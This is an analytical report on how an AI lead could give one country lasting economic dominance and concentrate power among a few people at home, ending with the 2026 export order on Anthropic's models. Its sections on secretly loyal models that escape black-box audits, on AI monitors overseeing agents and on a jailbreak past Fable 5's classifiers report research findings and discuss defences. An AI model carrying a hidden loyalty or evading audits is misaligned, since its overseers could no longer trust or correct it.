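If 51 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members of a winning bloc might foresee this and refuse to start. Davidson thinks this is less of a concern when a shared ideology such as democracy unites the bloc, or when the winner is a single country whose government can stop parts of it from breaking away. But shared democracy protects a bloc only to the extent that its members trust each other. An American president who has already cut off rivals could threaten allies with the same measures.

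Even overwhelming dominance might end once technology reached its limits, because the leader would have nothing left to invent and other countries could catch up. Davidson suggests that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have a far larger economy than any confined to the planet. It's unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

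Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more machines, factories and other physical capital than everyone else combined, which means over $400 trillion worth. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up, it would have to double its capital every month. Davidson thinks this is unlikely, though more plausible than it sounds. The home government would also have strong reasons to step in.

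### RAND's model of two blocs

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, offers a more detailed model. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower can no longer catch up through its own policies. The model follows two blocs and tracks several gaps between them:

- Technology: how much better the leader's AI is.
- Deployment: how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI.
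- Hardware: how many more chips, data centres and power supplies the leader has for running AI.
- Capital: how much more the leader has of everything else that production needs, such as buildings and machines.

Together these gaps determine the gap in income. Sytsma measures them in logarithms, so zero means that the blocs are equal and about 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, two equations govern the outcome:

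yearly change in technology gap = β × deployment gap − a × technology gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − b × deployment gap

Here β measures how much a bloc's AI improves through the data and experience gained from deployment, and ρ measures how much deployment grows as better AI becomes useful for more tasks. The damping rates a and b measure how quickly each gap would close on its own; the report writes them as negative numbers, λx and λz. Technology damping, a, comes from the spread of knowledge and the follower's efforts to catch up.

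The gaps widen without limit if β × ρ > a × b, that is, if learning and deployment reinforce each other faster than the two kinds of damping can close the gaps. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

In this example, β and ρ are both 0.15 and deployment damping is 0.2, all within the ranges that Sytsma uses. The leader starts with gaps of 0.2 in both technology and deployment, and investment follows productivity quickly. The two columns below differ only in technology damping.

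| | Technology damping 0.15 | Technology damping 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| β × ρ | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| a × b | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Leader's income relative to follower's, at the start | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After 20 years | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| After 40 years | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| Outcome | Convergence | Divergence |

A technology gap left to itself halves in under five years with damping of 0.15, and in about 14 years with damping of 0.05. Weight security, research secrecy and chip denial all slow the follower's catching up, which lowers technology damping, from the left column towards the right. Sytsma did not simulate a leader that guards its technology, but the equations leave little doubt about the direction. They also show that crossing the threshold need not lead to sudden dominance, since the leader in the right column is only 2.4 times as rich after 20 years.

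The flywheel is one of three routes to divergence. Another is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap grows by itself. This makes technology damping negative in the equations, so the gaps widen whatever the other values are.

The remaining route, the hardware moat, applies when a shortage of chips limits how much AI each bloc can use. The richer bloc spends its extra income on data centres, uses more AI, learns more from it and becomes richer still. If investment responds quickly, the gaps widen when

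β × μ > a × (c − μ)

where μ is how strongly extra income feeds into hardware and c is hardware damping, the rate at which the hardware gap would otherwise close. Take β = 0.3, μ = 0.05, a = 0.15 and c = 0.2. The left side is 0.015 and the right side 0.0225, so the follower catches up. If chip denial halves hardware damping to 0.1, the right side falls to 0.0075 and the leader pulls away. Lowering technology damping to 0.05 instead has exactly the same effect. In this example, then, strict chip controls could be enough without better weight security, and the reverse is also true.

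### How often does the leader end up dominant?

Nobody knows the values of these rates, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run and drawing most values at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then faded. Investment responded quickly to productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half. To pick out extreme outcomes, the report counts the runs in which the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower. If the two started equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year for 20 years to get that far ahead.

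| Head start | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

These figures average the runs with quick and slow investment. In the model, a longer head start makes the final gap larger but hardly changes how often it closes. Whether a lead lasts depends mainly on feedback and damping. A lead of a few months could therefore last if the follower had no good way to copy.

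Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) involved an intelligence explosion. The hardware moat accounted for 80 of the others and the development flywheel for 2. Pure flywheels are rare because a leader that keeps expanding its use of AI soon runs short of chips, and the hardware moat then takes over.

These shares depend on the values Sytsma chose to sample, so they aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew the report's version of technology damping evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, where positive values mean that the technology gap feeds itself. Five eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Combining this with the reported totals gives roughly the following.

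| | Runs | Gap closes | Gap widens slowly | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress feeds itself | 2,500 | 0 | 560 | 1,942 |
| AI progress does not feed itself | 1,500 | 840 | 570 | 82 |

The leader became a hundred times richer in nearly 80% of the runs with self-reinforcing progress, but in only about 5% of the others. The finding that half of all runs end in extreme dominance therefore mostly reflects how often the model assumed an intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely should expect far fewer such outcomes, though the gap still failed to close in over 40% of the runs without one.

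The upper limit of 0.50 depends on diffusion. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and assumed that only a quarter of the extra speed would become a lasting gap after others had copied what they could. If strict secrecy raised that quarter to a half, the upper limit would double. So security could both strengthen an intelligence explosion's effect on the gap and weaken the damping that counteracts it.

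The two main routes also differ in speed. According to the RAND article, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took three years.

### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma next tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's AI research and makes it harder for the leader to add hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it persuades other countries to keep the leader's AI out of their markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows the share of runs in which these responses prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have appeared by year 20.

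| Follower's response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |

Once an intelligence explosion is under way, the follower can do very little. Even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by only about a year in the runs where it still occurred. Acting earlier helps, because strong denial that began while the gap was still small prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps.

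Sytsma concludes that early action matters more than forceful action. The evidence is clearer in the simulations with an intelligence explosion. Without one, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points. Sytsma also assumes that the follower can obstruct the leader, but a country that already lacks chips may have few ways to deny them to others.

The leading state can counter the follower's denial efforts. Medium denial by the follower includes shifting technology damping by 0.04 in its own favour, and a leader that improves its security by a similar amount cancels that part of the effort. If early action is most effective for the follower, the same should be true for the leader, so guarding AI technology while the lead is small could have a large effect on how the competition ends.

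### What the models leave out

The rates in Sytsma's model stay constant however large the gap becomes. In reality, a follower might copy more as it fell further behind, because it would have more to gain. Sytsma's report acknowledges that, with this effect added, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever. The model also has only two blocs and no explicit trade, so it cannot represent a German factory that buys American AI and makes its own robots. Davidson treats trade more carefully but doesn't estimate how fast technology would spread.

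Both models also measure income, and a richer country cannot always dictate to a poorer one. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't tell North Korea what to do, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. An economic lead would give a country complete control over nuclear-armed rivals only if it also produced some way to neutralise their weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons, including most American allies, would have much less protection.

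### Most economists expect no such acceleration

Both arguments depend on AI changing growth dramatically, and most economists doubt that it will. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. Its working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American growth of only 2.5% a year. Official and private medium-run forecasts were typically 2.0%.

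The researchers also asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the respondents' forecast of 3.5% annual growth by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. If the United States grew at the higher rate for 24 years, its economy would end up about 30% larger than at the lower rate, far less than the hundredfold gap in RAND's simulations. The respondents also expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of the country's wealth, so they saw AI concentrating wealth within the country even at modest growth.

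These forecasts count against the growth models, because the respondents doubted the economic effect even when the question told them to assume rapid progress. The scenario stops short of what the models assume, however. AI that surpasses people at "many" tasks still leaves tasks that only people can do, and these can hold back the whole economy. RAND's main model has AI replace human labour completely. (An appendix relaxes this, which affects the timing and size of the gap but does not rule out divergence.)

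*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, collects estimates that show the same divide. Studies in which AI replaces only part of human labour find that it would raise output by about 1% to 45% in total, in most cases over ten years. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% or more every year. The Council's own analysis excludes AGI. Much of the disagreement about lasting dominance is about whether there will still be tasks that people have to do.

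### Does the American government want a lasting lead?

The title of the Council of Economic Advisers' paper refers to the period when the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The Council asks whether AI will bring a second such divergence but gives no firm answer. It does state the administration's aim as "American AI dominance", and it ends by describing what President Trump is doing to keep America in the lead.

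The paper describes a plan to achieve "global dominance through technology exports". The approval of H200 chip sales to China fits this approach. Exports make other countries dependent on American suppliers, which is a form of power, but they also spread technology that a government seeking dominance might be expected to hoard. By Davidson's reasoning, a country that sells its AI and chips widely would have trouble outgrowing its customers. The Council reports that the United States accounts for only 19% of ChatGPT's traffic and that middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's generative AI use in 2024.

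American policy has some features of the bloc Davidson describes. The Council praises Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members range from Japan, which makes chip equipment, to Qatar, which invests in data centres. The partnership could become a way to share AI among friendly countries and deny it to rivals. So far, though, the administration has both restricted chips and sold them, which falls short of the coordinated effort Davidson thinks dominance would require.

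Belief in lasting dominance could do harm even if the models are wrong. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage would itself endanger American security. A rival that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to act before the gap grows, and RAND's finding that a follower does best to act early supports doing so.

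## How does a national lead become power for a few people at home?

If the United States gets far ahead in AI, some Americans will gain much more from it than others, starting with those who can run the best models. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Combined with the security measures that protect the American lead, their reasoning becomes an argument with four premises:

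1. Security rules leave only a small circle of people who may use or inspect the best models.
2. Because there are few rivals, nobody outside the circle has comparable AI.
3. AI can replace the soldiers, officials and staff whose cooperation a power grab has always needed.
4. Overseers who lack comparable AI cannot detect abuse.

If all four are true, people inside the circle could seize power, or entrench power they already have, before anyone could stop them.

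In one of the report's invented scenarios, a government centralises AI development on national security grounds, an ordinary security decision that many people would support at the time. It restricts the most dangerous capabilities, but the president and a few senior officials keep access to the best hacking AI. Meanwhile, the army replaces more and more of its soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks the robots, disables some of them and uses the rest to impose martial law.

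### How small is the circle?

Anyone with access to a secret can leak it, so security officers try to limit how many people have access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes what it would take to keep out a determined foreign state. Many secure government sites admit only citizens, turn away people with close family in hostile countries, and look into employees' finances and private lives. Staff may have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. AI companies hire researchers from all over the world, many of whom would presumably lose access under such rules.

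Forethought calls it "exclusive access" when a few people have far stronger AI than everyone else. A company may restrict dangerous capabilities even among its own employees. But its chief executive could demand unmonitored use of everything, arguing that this saves time or reduces legal risk, and a president could demand the same, citing national security. Researchers now need the newest models to do their jobs, but once AI does those jobs, far fewer people at a company will need access.

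*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. People still set the overall direction and decide when to release a model, so Anthropic's leaders can't yet do without their staff.

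Competition widens access to AI, because companies make money by selling their models to as many people as possible. Access is therefore limited to a few people only for versions without safeguards and for unreleased models. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from April 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it.

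Such a delay matters more when progress is faster. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month delay would hide two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

### Would anyone outside have comparable AI?

At present, three American companies compete at the frontier, and the best downloadable models are about three months behind in general ability. If the leaders of one company used their newest model to seize power, the other two companies and the government could respond with models that are nearly as good.

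Forethought expects the number of frontier developers to shrink, for three reasons. Training costs are rising, and businesses with high initial costs and low costs per extra customer tend towards monopoly. The first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead of the others. Finally, the government might merge the companies into one project, which could give that project a lead of many years.

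Rising costs alone probably wouldn't leave just one developer. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson point out that if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. American law also discourages monopolies. A sudden jump ahead by one company is harder to rule out, though Hadshar and Davidson think regulators could keep its lead from becoming overwhelming, for example by making the company sell cheap access to models close to its best. A government-ordered merger could remove all domestic rivals at once, and security is one of the main reasons a government might order one.

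### How security could lead to a single project

Outsiders estimated in 2025 and 2026 that no company was close to being able to stop a determined state. Belfield doubts that companies will reach that level of security voluntarily. Strict rules would slow research and drive away staff, and a company that adopted them alone would fall behind its competitors. Some of the rules might also be illegal. For instance, an American employer may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it.

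The government would therefore have to get involved, by setting standards or running the security itself. Once it is vetting staff and guarding buildings, it may find one site easier to protect than four. It could also combine the companies' chips for larger training runs. A government that regards a model as a military secret will also want to decide who uses it, as the United States did with its licence requirement of June 2026. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, after the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

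None of these steps is inevitable. The government could set the same high standard for every company and help each one meet it. It could also obtain the AI it needs through defence contracts, as it does with aircraft. For these reasons, Hadshar and Davidson consider a single project plausible but not certain.

### One project or several?

Hadshar and Davidson compare a single Western project, in effect an American one, with several competing projects. They call their essay a rough research note and find most of the effects uncertain.

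| | Effect of having one project | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | Less | Regulation could also reduce it, and companies sometimes compete to be safer |
| Racing with China | Unclear | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead, but China might centralise too |
| Concentration of power | More | A well-designed project would concentrate it less |
| Security of the weights | Unclear | One project is easier to guard but more tempting to attack |

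A single AI project with no rivals would concentrate power in three ways. First, it would have more resources than any one company does now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise or the motive to expose its misconduct. Second, everyone else would have worse AI, since competition makes companies sell better models sooner and at lower prices. Third, the project and the government would become more dependent on each other. A president has time to work closely with one project but not with many, so if there were several companies, some would probably stay at a distance from the government.

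The government could try to recreate some of this competition inside a single project, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. Hadshar and Davidson think such arrangements would be less reliable than real rivals. Competing companies share their best models because they would otherwise lose customers, but a monopoly could stop sharing without that risk.

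A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. It would also be a more valuable target, which might provoke stronger and earlier attacks, before its defences were ready. If it grew big enough, it might employ more people and occupy more buildings than the separate companies would have. Hadshar and Davidson think the weights would be harder to steal but that China would try harder to steal them, so they expect centralisation to protect models better against weaker thieves than against China.

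Their best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad" because of the power it would concentrate. They hold this view loosely and are more confident that nobody should be sure centralisation is good. They think how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

One obvious reply is that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, because a thief needs only one frontier model. Suppose each of four companies has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one company loses its weights is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. A single project would be less secure than the four together only if it were more than three times as vulnerable as each company. But if the government brought all four companies up to a standard at which each had only a 2% chance, the chance of at least one loss would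 be about 8%, lower than for a single project at 10%. So the security standard can matter more than the number of projects. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies, though they say they are not experts on this.

Another reply is that government projects are often slow, and people who fear losing control of AI might welcome a few more years to prepare. Hadshar and Davidson list bureaucracy as one reason a single project might not lengthen the American lead. Whether slowness helps depends on whether China slows down as well.

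A third reply is that AI escaping human control could be a much bigger danger than people abusing it. If merging the companies made losing control much less likely, it could be worth the concentration of power. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals at under 10%, which is lower than many estimates in the field, and acknowledge that a higher estimate might change their conclusion.

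### An allied project

Belfield proposes a single project shared by several democracies. The United States would lead a partnership with its allies and the main AI and chip companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet. The partners would begin with a pilot and enlarge it if it went well. Eventually chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Other developers could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. Restricting sales this way would apply chip denial at home, and Belfield admits that it would concentrate development further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

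Belfield ranks this plan, an allied project, against a purely national project and private companies. The national project comes first for security but last for resistance to misuse, because the government could use it to undermine democracy. The allied project comes second for security and first for resistance to misuse, safety, legitimacy and peacefulness, but last for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, but they describe the trade-off well, since the arrangement that best protects the weights from foreigners is also the easiest for a government to abuse.

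Allies might restrain an American president because the United States needs what they have, such as the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that make its chips. It would also be hard to persuade several governments and companies to join a secret plot. But Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after informing or consulting the others, who could object or leave but not vote. Leaving would become less attractive as the project pulled ahead, since an ally that left would lose access to the best AI. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, and the United States then excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

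The plan also assumes that training will become too expensive for almost any company, so that power concentrates anyway. Belfield accepts that large algorithmic improvements would weaken this case. Kaplan's account of the Claude models suggests that these are already happening, which makes it more likely that several companies could continue without merging.

### Can AI replace the helpers?

Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going. Coups are rare in established democracies partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought argues that AI could remove this protection by replacing soldiers, officials and workers with machines that obey one person. A leader would not need to automate the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with only a few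 battalions because those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

Developers could build obedient machines without a sinister motive. In another of the report's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state argues that the robots should obey the commander-in-chief, so the developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state but doesn't specify which comes first. The robots may then carry out orders from a leader who is breaking the law.

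Robots that refuse unlawful orders, as a conscientious soldier would, would restore the lost protection. But it's hard to specify what a robot should do when the president and the courts disagree about the law, which is when a refusal would matter most. The people who commission the robots also help decide which orders the robots refuse.

A leader who already holds office could gain a great deal of power without robots. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could monitor far more people and prosecute opponents for offences that prosecutors normally ignore. Forethought also compares AI to oil. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to become less accountable because they depend less on taxpayers, and a government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies might become less accountable for the same reason.

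In late 2026, AI is replacing people fastest at the AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI now writes over 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. Civil servants use AI a lot but still do their jobs. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report survey data showing that 64% of American federal employees use it daily or several times a week. Armies are probably furthest from automation, because they need reliable machines as well as software.

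If this order holds, the leaders of AI companies will be able to do without their staff years before a president can do without soldiers. An engineer who is asked to build something illegal can refuse or tell a journalist. A chief executive who has replaced the engineers with obedient AI has fewer employees who might do either.

### Can overseers detect abuse?

Such an executive might build a secret loyalty into an AI model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular person's or organisation's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. Forethought fears that a loyalty could spread, because AI secretly loyal to an executive would help to develop the next generation of models and give them the same loyalty. Years later the army might buy a descendant of the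 original model, test it thoroughly and fail to detect the loyalty.

Models probably can't yet scheme for someone over a long period. Banerjee and Aarne judge that they lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to do so, though they may gain these soon. Simpler versions already exist. The position paper reports that researchers can train hidden loyalties into open-weight models, and that a widely used frontier model consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Outsiders noticed this, which suggests they can catch crude favouritism at least some of the time.

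Researchers are also testing how well auditors detect hidden behaviours in AI models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with such behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, for auditors to practise on. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model rarely detected a narrow loyalty, whereas checks on its training data did reveal one.

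That result suggests that overseers can fail because the company won't show them enough, as well as because their own AI is too weak. Where access is the problem, a regulator with ordinary tools and complete training records might do better than one with superb AI and no records. This may change if hidden loyalties become much more sophisticated, and Forethought considers it an open question whether detection will keep up.

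For now, overseers have little access. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the leading companies, and other AI monitors the rest. The companies publish information about this voluntarily and irregularly, using measures they choose themselves. In the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. Pistillo and colleagues are mainly concerned about AI that escapes its developers' control, but the same gaps would hide a developer who misused AI.

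Merging the companies would make hidden loyalties even harder to detect. The merged project would know far more than anyone else about how to create and find them, so only its own staff and AI could audit its models properly, and that AI might itself be disloyal. With several projects, the government could have one company's AI check another's. Competing developers give people more places to plant a loyalty, but they also limit the damage a single disloyal model could do.

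A secretive single project would shrink the circle, remove rivals and weaken auditors together, so the four premises are not independent. If they were, and each had an even chance of being true, all four would be true only about 6% of the time. Because they are linked, the risk could be much closer to the chance that such a project comes about and automates its staff.

### What secrecy does to oversight

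Kokotajlo expects that the first company to build AGI would keep it secret for months, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and government intervention. Perhaps a few dozen people would then have to find out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

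That group would also have to settle questions that are not technical, such as whether to use the AI against the company's critics or to find out which employees are talking to journalists. It would also have to decide whom the AI should obey if the company and the government disagreed.

Kokotajlo thinks even company leaders with bad intentions would want to involve the president. If a whistleblower told a president who knew nothing about the project, the president might shut it down. But if the company had already asked the president to help keep China from getting the AI, the president would be more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, because any of them might leak. The government and the company might otherwise restrain each other, but security would give them a shared reason to keep everyone else out.

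The Manhattan Project is the standard example of such secrecy. According to Belfield, the government concealed its funding from Congress, the cabinet and even the vice-president. Kokotajlo adds that the project's leaders feared Congress would stop paying for it. Soviet spies still learned a great deal about the bomb, so the secrecy worked against the project's domestic overseers but not against the foreign rival. One wartime project is limited evidence of what would happen with AI.

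Secrecy can also lead well-intentioned people to make bad decisions. Belfield blames it in part for several Cold War panics, such as the American belief in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Few people could see the evidence, so few could challenge it. A small group that wrongly believed China was about to overtake the United States might take similar risks with AI.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because it might make competitors race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China will probably find out what American companies are doing. He isn't certain of this, and if he is wrong about China, secrecy is more useful than he assumes.

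### Security that also binds the people in charge

A strong reply to much of this argument is that good security restricts insiders as well as foreigners. An executive who wants a private copy of a model with its refusals removed needs the same weights that a spy does, and can take them if security is poor. Strict security makes this harder, and can also make it harder to plant a hidden loyalty in a model.

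Forethought agrees, and recommends strong security that holds even against a company's most senior executives, whom it considers the greatest threat. Several measures could help:

- Access: Staff use models without safeguards only through a system that records and monitors every request, or only after several people approve.
- Separate duties: Different teams control different stages of a model's development, so no single team can tamper with all of it.
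- Code review: Several people check all the code that goes into developing a model.
- Fingerprints: The company computes a short code, called a hash, from the finished weights and stores it in several safe places. If anyone changes the weights later, the hash no longer matches.

A fingerprint can't show whether someone planted a loyalty in a model before the company took the fingerprint, so it works only alongside controls on training. Engineers also routinely adjust models for research, and each adjustment could remove a model's refusals. Forethought says preventing this will take more research.

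Banerjee and Aarne distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping a model secret, from integrity, which means keeping anyone from secretly altering it. RAND's security levels concern confidentiality, and Banerjee and Aarne know of no comparable standard for integrity. A company could therefore meet SL5 and still have a chief executive who can change what its models do.

Executives are also harder to restrain than other insiders because they can often override security controls, can give plausible business reasons for unusual access, and may influence the people who investigate them. Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as examples of what can happen when powerful people in a company answer to nobody. They add that junior engineers pose a different danger, because they work directly on the training data and the weights and attract less attention.

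Requiring several people to approve a decision works best when they are independent of each other. A rule that three people must agree offers little protection if the chief executive picks all three. Restricting access to prevent leaks leaves fewer independent people to choose from, so it can weaken protection against the insiders with the most control.

A determined leader could abolish many of these controls. Forethought still expects them to help, because some people would abuse power only if it were easy. Controls that an outsider helps enforce are harder to abolish, because the leader needs the outsider's consent.

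### Secret weights and secret capabilities

Governments and companies tend to introduce weight security and general secrecy together, but the two have different effects on abuse at home.

| What stays secret | Whom this keeps out | Effect on abuse at home |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Thieves, and insiders who want a private copy | Makes it harder |
| What the best models can do | Rivals, but also legislators, most employees and the public | Makes it easier |
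| Who uses them, and for what | Foreign spies, but also anyone who might notice misuse | Makes it easier |
| Training data and methods | Rivals, but also auditors | Makes hidden loyalties easier |

Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which the public would know what the newest models can do and could criticise the people in charge. Scientists could study the models, but nobody outside would get the weights. The same small group would still make the decisions, though with many more people watching. This is compatible with very strict weight security.

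When a company publishes its model's capabilities, rivals learn what is possible, as they did from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Kokotajlo thinks that company leaders and officials will exaggerate how much this helps rivals, since foreign intelligence services probably know much of the information already. A company can also report what its model does without explaining how it built the model.

Secrecy and auditing are hardest to reconcile for training data and methods. Auditors may need them to find a hidden loyalty in a model, but a valuable method can be short enough to memorise, so every auditor with full access could leak it. A government that wants both a long lead and effective audits will have to accept some of that risk.

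## What did the 2026 export order on Anthropic's models show?

Much of the argument about domestic power concentration rests on hypothetical scenarios, but three real cases from 2026 are relevant. In June the US government caused two of the world's best AI models to go offline for everyone. A few months earlier, Anthropic had decided by itself which organisations could use its most dangerous model, and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on military use. These cases show who decides when only a few people control the best AI, and how quickly they can act, although none of the three was a power grab.

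### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Anyone who got around Fable 5's safeguards might therefore gain access to abilities that Anthropic meant only for that group.

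Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. This included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

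Lutnick relaxed the order two weeks later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes a letter of 26 June that let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline until a further letter on 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, and customers regained access the next day.

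### Why did the government act?

The administration blamed Anthropic's conduct as well as the jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former chief White House adviser on AI, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export order was a reluctant last resort. By his account, the jailbreak gave users something like a working cyber weapon. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

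Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the jailbreak had revealed a few simple software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested on the same task could also write that code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreign states nothing, because they could get the same help from a Chinese model. Cutting off access made more sense if the administration is right, because anyone with an account could then have had hacking abilities that no open-weight model tested by AISI matched until October. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, considered both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI's view supports Anthropic's account, but the report of it comes from Anthropic. The original letter contained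 no evidence that outsiders could check.

Some observers suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, points to the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company earlier in the year, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. But Axios reports that OpenAI's newest model had also gone through government reviews, which OpenAI called unsustainable. Hostility to Anthropic may have affected how harshly officials acted, but they were evidently worried about other companies' models too.

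### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, at the cost of also blocking more harmless programming requests. It also made four commitments to the government:

- Early access: Officials can test models that significantly advance security-relevant abilities, and the models' safeguards, before general release.
- Information: Anthropic will quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
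- Resources: Anthropic will assign staff to joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
- Standards: Anthropic will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to these commitments. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

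Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so it was partly promising to do more of that work. The commitments are sensible safety measures that give officials a better chance of noticing a dangerous model in time. They also let the executive branch see new models before Congress, the courts or the public do, and nothing Anthropic announced gives them similar access.

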